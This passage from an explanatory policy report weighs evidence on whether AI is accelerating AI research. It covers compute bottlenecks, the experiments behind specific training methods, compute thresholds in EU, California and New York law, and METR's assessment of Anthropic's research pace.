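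Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the productivity gain per point has been about 9 per cent. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points from February 2025 to the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, so by this estimate the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. The economists think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, so the average may understate the present figure.

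The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point, so a gain of 9 per cent a point would exceed it. But engineers' labour is only one input to research. If their fourfold productivity gain is given labour's weight of 0.55, it adds only about 5 per cent a point, which is below even the lower threshold.

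A shortage of compute could also weaken the feedback as labour grows. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 0.5, 1 per cent more labour initially raises the pace of progress by 0.55 per cent, but only by 0.11 per cent once labour has grown tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence on how well labour can replace compute inconclusive, so they cannot say whether the feedback will weaken in this way.

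Besides compute, AI self-improvement may be limited by the parts of training that AI is poor at improving. If two steps each take half the compute and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. Under this model, progress could come in a quick burst, then slow down once the easy improvements are gone. AI might also get much better at optimising code without getting better at the rest of research, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

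In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They do not find any of the arguments for a bottleneck overwhelming, including the one about compute.

### The case that compute need not prevent an explosion

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone makes AI progress accelerate. Sceptics often take their value for σ, the elasticity of substitution, from other industries. In American manufacturing, σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. With equal weights on labour and compute, that value would limit AI progress to about six times its present speed, even with unlimited superhuman researchers. Estimates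 of σ from across the economy give limits of about 2 to 100 times the present speed.

Davidson replies that these figures come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change the ratio of labour to compute by many factors of ten, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In one survey, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone in their field were as good as a company's top employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. Such a small survey is only weak support, but it concerns AI research rather than factories.

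He also argues that research needs compute only to run experiments, and that each experiment takes less compute as software improves. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. Eth and Davidson (2025) likewise argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback from better software to faster research could outweigh diminishing returns without any new hardware.

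A sceptic can reply that companies need experiments close to the size of their largest models, and that better algorithms do not let them run more of these. A company that can train better models with the same chips will want to test ideas on the better models. Forethought responds that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments each year, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument against a strict need for such experiments, but it relies on worldwide totals. A single developer could have kept its number of large tests steady by raising its spending on experiments and final runs together. Experiments on individual methods can show more directly whether small tests are enough.

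History is also evidence against strong complementarity between labour and raw compute. Developers' compute has grown far faster than their staff. If the two had to be used in fixed proportions, companies would by now have more chips than their researchers could use, and would be spending a smaller share of their money on chips. Instead, they keep buying more. This objection does not apply to the version based on large experiments, because the experiments have grown too.

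Davidson also considers a ceiling of less than ten times today's pace implausible, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software. He bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers and accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling. He gives most weight to the argument that a developer has several ways to improve AI, including better data and better tools around an existing model. The developer would choose whichever needed the least compute, so a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion only if it blocked all of them.

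He concludes that σ is probably between about 0.83 and 1. The exact value matters little at first, but a great deal once labour has grown substantially. With equal weights, ten times the labour speeds up progress 2.8 times if σ is 0.83 and 3.2 times if it is 1, while 100,000 times the labour speeds it up 20 times and 316 times respectively. Even a 20-fold speed-up would leave governments very little time to react. Forethought gives a tentative 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements will at some point contribute as much in one year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

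Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the period after AI can automate AI research, with compute held constant. Progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before, and possibly more than 10 times, but not 30 times without a new paradigm. The study says nobody should trust the exact numbers.

### What each view implies for a cap on research compute

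These models assume a fixed supply of chips, and a cap that froze a company's research compute would create that condition. The cap would also remove a large source of ordinary progress. Kwa calculates that compute, which is tripling every year and has a weight of 0.45, raises research input about 1.6-fold a year, not counting AI's own work as a researcher. A cap would also block a slower loop described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which better models earn more money, which buys more chips.

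If labour and compute are complements, a compute cap also lowers the ceiling in direct proportion. At σ = 0.5, a company left with a quarter of its compute could never exceed 56 per cent of today's pace, however many AI researchers it had. The same cut would be less restrictive at the bottom of Davidson's range, where the ceiling would fall from 32 times today's pace to 8 times, which would still be extremely fast.

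If they are substitutes, a cap slows progress but does not determine whether it becomes explosive, because that depends on r, which does not change with the number of chips. Tadepalli's model also does not include the number of chips among the conditions for an explosion. Tadepalli suggests that policymakers slow efficiency gains instead, and calculates that reducing the return on efficiency by about 6 per cent would rule out an explosion at the central estimate. But efficiency gains are ideas, which governments find much harder to restrict than chips. On this view, a cap could still delay an explosion, though projections of the delay depend heavily on the assumed elasticity.

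If research needs near-frontier experiments, a rule that limits only the size of a training run would hold back the next model but could speed up the search for better methods. For example, if a regulator halved the largest permitted run and left research compute unchanged, a company could run twice as many experiments at any given fraction of the maximum size.

Whether a compute cap also limits AI agents may matter more than the elasticity, σ. The 54 per cent figure assumes that a cap cuts compute for experiments and leaves labour untouched. But if AI agents did nearly all the research and the cap covered the chips they run on, a cut to a quarter would reduce both inputs to a quarter, and the pace would fall to 25 per cent at any value of σ. This is becoming a practical question, as OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown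 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that developers measure the elasticity by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Few managers could answer precisely enough for this to be useful. With a labour weight of 0.55, doubling the researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 1.38 at σ = 0.5, 1.46 at σ = 1 and 1.51 at σ = 2. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the three cases much better, but no manager has ever had that many.

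## Experiments and training records: how much compute new methods need

Economic models don't settle whether researchers can test new methods with small experiments or need runs close to the size of the largest models. The history of individual methods gives more direct evidence, because researchers have published how they developed many of the techniques in current models, and others can rerun those techniques at different sizes to see where they help. This history also matters for laws that cover models based on their training compute.

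### What 36 methods took to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both models were among the best openly released models of their time, and Meta and DeepSeek described their training in detail. Barnett traced the methods the companies cited for these models and three predecessors to the papers that introduced them.

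Barnett estimated the total operations in each method's original experiments by adding up the training compute of every model in the paper. Barnett also recorded hardware capacity, the combined speed of the chips in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s), because some methods need many chips at once for only a short time. The table gives five examples. Its last column is a rough conversion that assumes H100s running at 30 per cent of their rated speed.

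| Method | Purpose | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into word fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 23 | 1 hour |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of modern language models | 4 × 10^19 | 85 | 5 hours |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps a model's internal numbers in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 | 16 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central calculation without changing its result | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | 3 days |
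| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's memory over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 | Needs about 50 H100s |

Barnett then counts how many of the 36 methods would have fitted under hypothetical caps. About half would have fitted under a cap on operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's leading model of 2019, and about half under a hardware cap of eight H100s. A quarter would fit under any cap on operations, mostly because they run the same calculation more efficiently and so need only short tests.

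Both caps are far stricter than anything a government is likely to impose on a frontier developer. One per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would still have supplied more than 2,000 groups of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods dramatically. This conclusion is unwelcome to Barnett, who thinks giving up some speed for safety is probably worthwhile.

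The number of operations used to develop each new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that took negligible compute. If current trends continue to 2028, the median method will take about 10^24 FLOP and a thousand H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress. But the largest training runs have grown faster, at about fourfold a year, so the experiments behind a typical published method have been shrinking relative to those runs. This is some evidence against the view that useful tests must grow in step with the largest models.

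The figures cover only what researchers reported. They leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, either of which could take much more compute than the experiments in the original paper. They also leave out the secret methods of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all work after pretraining. But researchers on a tight budget would stop poor experiments sooner and look for methods that need fewer chips.

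A more serious limitation is that Barnett gives every method the same weight. Losing half of the methods could eliminate almost all the progress or very little of it, depending on which half.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablation experiments to break down an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In these experiments, they removed components from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

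Most of the changes, taken singly, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with a generous allowance for methods they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold at small scale.

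They found most of the rest by training both designs at several sizes. Suppose that loss above the minimum no model can beat falls as C^(−a) for an old method and C^(−b) for a new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. To match the old method at compute C, the new one needs compute proportional to C^(a/b), so its advantage grows as C^(1 − a/b). If a/b were 0.8, every hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the advantage by 100^0.2, or about 2.5.

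The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2017 gives a 77-fold saving. The improvements to transformers since 2017 that the team tested save about the same proportion of compute at every size.

A change in how developers divide compute between model size and data also matters more at large scale. According to a widely used 2020 scaling law, most extra compute should go into larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier law wasted little compute in small runs but increasingly more in larger ones.

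Extrapolated to 2023, the known improvements give a 3,360-fold gain, or about 11.7 doublings. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of those doublings. Gundlach and colleagues infer that better methods have mostly helped developers with a lot of compute.

The largest model in these scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the extrapolation is a long one. It also leaves much of the 22,000-fold estimate unexplained. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which produced that estimate, also tested for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. But it relied on historical records, in which later models were usually also larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Controlled experiments separate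 the two better, but their results deserve more weight on whether such gains exist than on exactly how large they are.

If many gains from better methods depend on scale, a limit on training runs would also limit those gains. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A above 100 adds nothing unless the developer also gets more compute.

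They also suggest a different reading of the evidence, that developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. Under a strict limit, developers would look for methods that work well within it, and nobody knows how many such methods exist.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) thinks scale-dependent algorithms are probably a small problem for forecasts of self-improving AI. He argues that the size of the problem depends on how companies measure their progress. If they compare new methods with ones from a few months earlier, their compute has hardly grown in between, so little of the measured gain comes from scale. Davidson is guessing that companies measure progress this way, because their practices are private, and he asks them to publish the data that would test this.

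### A contest on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Eight H100s is the same hardware limit that Barnett considered. Anyone can inspect the code behind each record.

METR (2026) analysed the 77 training-time records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, almost all of the gain came from doing fewer operations, and very little from running the same operations faster.

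At least one discovery from the contest proved useful on a much larger scale. Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, appeared in the third record, and Chinese developers later used it to train the frontier-scale models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Someone with eight chips can therefore find a method that helps on thousands, but developers with far more compute had to confirm that Muon did.

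The rest of the record is weaker evidence of what people can discover with few chips. Techniques that contributors imported from papers and software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0-fold, and ideas that originated in the contest gave only 1.6-fold. Under a worldwide cap, contributors might have had fewer outside ideas to import. The records also omit failed attempts, and some of the tricks may not help with larger models.

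At this scale, researchers' time seems much scarcer than chips. In July, METR (2026) estimated that the human labour for each further 1 per cent improvement cost very roughly $2,500. At $2 per chip-hour, one record-speed run costs about 40 cents, so the same money would pay for about 6,500 runs. If AI agents became good at this work, they could make many more discoveries of this kind without using many chips.

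So far, AI agents share the credit for four of the 77 training records. METR rates the ideas behind all four as fairly shallow, though recent human contributions look similar. In METR's own trials, which cost more than $10,000, agents were better value than people only on budgets somewhere between $0 and $3,000.

### Cheap to discover, expensive to use

Barnett measures the compute needed to find a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measure the compute needed to benefit from one. The two can differ enormously. The transformer's inventors ran experiments that would take eight H100s about five hours, yet most of its advantage over older designs appears only in very large training runs. A cap on research compute would hardly have delayed its invention, but a cap on the size of training runs would have kept developers from getting most of the benefit.

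However, small experiments can mislead. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 scaling law partly to the small models used to derive it. A developer limited to small tests might make a similar mistake without being able to notice it. It might also drop a method that looks useless on a small model but would be valuable on a large one. A cap on research compute may therefore hinder researchers more in identifying which ideas are worth using than in coming up with them.

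Many good methods start in small experiments, but choosing among them sometimes takes large tests. This fits neither extreme in the economists' debate about whether research needs near-frontier experiments. After a moderate cut in research compute, a frontier developer would still have plenty of chips for small tests and could keep running large ones, though fewer of them. Only a very severe cut would threaten both small and large tests.

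The competitive effects depend on what the rule limits. A low ceiling on training runs would remove the large developers' main advantage in using new methods, which would help smaller rivals catch up. A proportional cut in research compute would preserve the ranking, since the largest developer could still run more large tests than its rivals.

### What existing compute thresholds require

The three best-known laws with compute thresholds differ in where they draw the line and what duties apply above it.

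| Law | Training compute | Size of company | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Any | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Some duties for all, most for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a report on each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
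| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

In the EU, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The European rule therefore depends less on the exact threshold than the American ones do.

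Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the National Law Review. The law sets no particular safety standard, according to a California Assembly analysis. Companies must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the California Legislature's *CA SB53*. These summaries could give officials some information about AI agents that do research. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy.

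New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that identified large developers by their spending on training compute. It later switched to a revenue test like California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed a similar law, and *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares that law with New York's and California's.

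All these laws allow a company to train a model of any size if it carries out the duties they impose. California may go further. In November 2026, a state report recommended mandatory safety standards, emergency shutdown powers and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations would need new legislation.

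### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan (2026) acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that some of these models advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with final training runs being a small part of what developers spend.

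SB 53 still covers Anthropic despite the disclosure, because one model above the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs is enough to make the company a frontier developer. But when Anthropic releases a Claude model below the threshold, it need not publish the report that the law requires for each frontier model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

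A cap would have had the same weakness. A law forbidding training runs above 10^26 FLOP from the start of 2026 would still have allowed Anthropic to train most of that year's Claude models.

The news also worried people who want an international agreement to slow AI down. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user backslashN points out that many proposals rely on monitoring large computing clusters, which works less well if smaller ones are enough. At the utilisation assumed above, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 39 days, using less than 15 megawatts. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in those models, monitoring large clusters would still be worthwhile for now.

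### How fast a fixed threshold falls behind

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ g^t FLOP after t years. The compute needed will fall to a tenth after ln(10) ÷ ln(g) years.

Estimates of g vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2025) put it at about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Several earlier estimates, collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), are between three and four. An estimate that counts every stage of training is about ten. For models the size of GPT-2, two analyses that METR cites find a gain of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019, as one would expect if many improvements help mainly at large scale.

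| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65-fold | 6.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 55 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

Suppose a model only just met California's threshold when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, developers could train an equally capable model below the EU's threshold by about April 2027. To keep covering the same level of capability, legislators would have to cut their threshold to a sixth of its value every year.

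A threshold that fell this fast would soon cover very small projects. After five years it would be about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $24,000, well within a university's budget. The sixfold rate may not last that long, because methods that help mainly at large scale would save less compute as training runs shrank.

A fixed compute threshold can keep covering models at the frontier, though not all models at a given level of capability, if developers increase their training compute quickly enough. After a decade of rapid growth, legislators could reasonably have expected them to do so. The Claude models show that a leading developer can advance the frontier without crossing the threshold each time.

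### Reinforcement learning and inference

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This can improve a model greatly without changing how well it predicts text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of three successive Claude Sonnet models, which had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss.

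Capabilities have also improved faster since developers began to rely on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The timing only roughly matches the rise of this method, and developers were changing other things too.

Developers cannot avoid the SB 53 or EU compute thresholds simply by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and later modifications, and the EU counts all compute intended to improve a model before its release. McCandlish has said that Anthropic's figure of 10^26 also includes reinforcement learning. Still, a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more capability than a FLOP of pretraining, so two models with the same total compute could differ greatly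 in what they can do.

Training thresholds leave a larger gap by not counting inference compute. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or run thousands of copies as research agents, without adding to the training total. A training threshold would treat a company running a hundred copies of a model the same as one running a million copies of an identical model. For a government worried about recursive self-improvement, the number of copies doing research may matter more than training compute.

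### Other ways to decide who is covered

Revenue tests exempt small companies and universities, which would otherwise face the same duties as OpenAI if a compute threshold were lowered. But the American laws apply the revenue test in addition to the compute threshold, so a rich company whose models all stay below the threshold has no duties under SB 53, however capable those models are.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and add a spending test. It would cover developers above that threshold that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded company that had not yet sold anything, but it probably would not cover developers like MiniMax and Z.ai, whose research compute cost far less than $1 billion in the periods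 they disclosed.

McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains its models more efficiently. Outsiders can't check this while other developers keep their figures secret. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold would offset only about 15 months of gains.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in the state's law, including the compute threshold. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this review to the concern that efficiency gains would let developers train riskier models with less compute. But the department can only advise, and changing the threshold requires the legislature to act. A formula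 in the law could lower the threshold automatically, but if the formula relied on a poor estimate of efficiency gains, the threshold could be wrong for years.

Capability tests address the problem most directly because they measure what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. Anthropic's framework suggests adding a capability test over time. Kaplan proposes combining such tests with checks on whether a model can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. Kaplan also proposes giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal processes.

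However, developers can run these tests only once a model exists, perhaps after their own researchers have begun using it, whereas they can estimate a training run's compute before it starts. Better prompting or longer reasoning can also reveal abilities that the first tests missed. A regulator could use a low compute threshold to decide which models to test, and use the results to decide which duties apply. This approach would still miss a dangerous model that took very little compute to train.

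## An inside assessment: what sped up research at Anthropic

If AI already speeds up AI research, the effect should appear first inside a frontier developer, where outsiders can rarely look. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR researchers inside the company to find out how much faster its models were improving, and why. The cause matters most for a limit on research compute, which would do little if compute had not contributed to the speed-up.

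### Eleven weeks of access

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about fifteen interviews and on internal data about benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The scores covered models that Anthropic had not released, though METR neither requested nor received access to them. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

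METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

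METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. That worry is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the central conclusion without the missing evidence. Even with it, they might not be able to confirm or reject the conclusion, because METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

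### How much faster

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to open-ended work, such as choosing what to study next.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted a trend to the scores of successive models and compared its slope before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, it could use the date when most Anthropic employees got access. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year, and implies that the earlier trend was about 15.

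| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| A one-off jump, then a steeper trend (dprkay) | 1.63 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models are included in the fit and on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise,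 or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Adding the newer, unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models don't fit that explanation. The user dprkay thinks there was both a jump and a moderate acceleration afterwards.

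An index also becomes less able to measure progress once models score close to the maximum on most of its benchmarks. METR found this problem in Anthropic's data, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills used in AI research are getting harder to measure in public models as well.

There is fairly good evidence that research at Anthropic sped up, but weaker evidence that its pace doubled. METR leans towards a doubling partly because of information it saw but cannot publish.

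### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR reached this subjective judgement by weighing interviews and internal data against other possible causes, and calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

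METR confidently rules out one cause of the speed-up, faster growth in training compute. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain a break from the old trend only if its growth had sped up, and METR had Anthropic's internal figures to compare. Kaplan later disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which fits this finding.

Other causes are harder to dismiss. One interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the LessWrong user nostalgebraist suggests that one of them may have been training models to reason by large-scale reinforcement learning. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained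 this way, while Anthropic's did not speed up similarly until late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because the assistants of 2024 were not good enough.

This explains a single rise in Anthropic's research pace quite well, but it would explain less if the pace kept rising through 2026. There are too few published scores to tell whether the pace rose once or several times.

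One researcher did credit AI in an interview, saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that was too small and crude, and in which the company counted missing answers as "no".

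The polls also measure something different from progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, with a real fourfold gain in labour, the company would be equally happy if AI vanished and every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, a true 12-fold gain would make progress 3.9 times faster on the same compute, well above anything METR found.

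### The case that compute did much of the work

METR ruled out training compute, not the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli builds a reanalysis on that gap, starting from Greenblatt's formula:

pace of progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

This is the production function with an elasticity of exactly 1. If AI doubles what researchers get done and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. An extra unit of compute also yields 1.46 times as much progress as before, because researchers have more ideas waiting to be tested. In the formula, this yield depends on the ratio of labour to compute.

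A company that notices this will add research compute. If chip prices and the value of progress haven't changed, it should keep adding chips until the ratio returns to its old level, which happens when research compute has also doubled. Progress is then 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add, AI supplied 55 per cent of the gain and compute 45 per cent.

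Tadepalli applies this split to the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reports the resulting shares as 44 per cent from AI, 36 per cent from research compute and 20 per cent unexplained.

Tadepalli acknowledges that the cost of chips is the weak point. A developer that wants more research compute must buy it or take it from training runs and customers, and each additional chip may cost more than the last. If so, the developer would stop adding chips sooner. The table applies Greenblatt's formula to several cases in which AI has doubled researchers' productivity.

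| Rise in the cost of an extra chip when research compute doubles | Growth in research compute | AI's part of the combined effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5 times | 1.2 times | 81% | 64% |
| 4 times | 1.2 times | 85% | 68% |
| Company adds no chips | None | 100% | 80% |

The claim that AI's share is below half is fragile. By the same formula, AI's share passes half once doubling research compute makes an extra chip about 15 per cent more expensive. Anthropic's costs probably rose faster than that during its 2026 compute shortage.

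Tadepalli replies that if labour and compute are complements, as some of the interviews suggest, compute's share of the combined effect is larger, and AI's share stays below 75 per cent even if the cost of an extra chip quadruples. One interviewee described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Tadepalli also does not believe that Anthropic was slow to react. AI would supply 80 per cent of the combined effect at constant prices only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and developers think constantly about how to allocate compute. A much higher weight for labour would also support METR's figure, but developers spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests a weight below 0.55.

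The reanalysis shows only what Anthropic had reason to do. Josh You finds that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, compared with threefold a year at OpenAI. Anthropic could therefore afford more experiments. But research compute could explain a break in the trend only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before, and total spending cannot establish that. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, which might have helped, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

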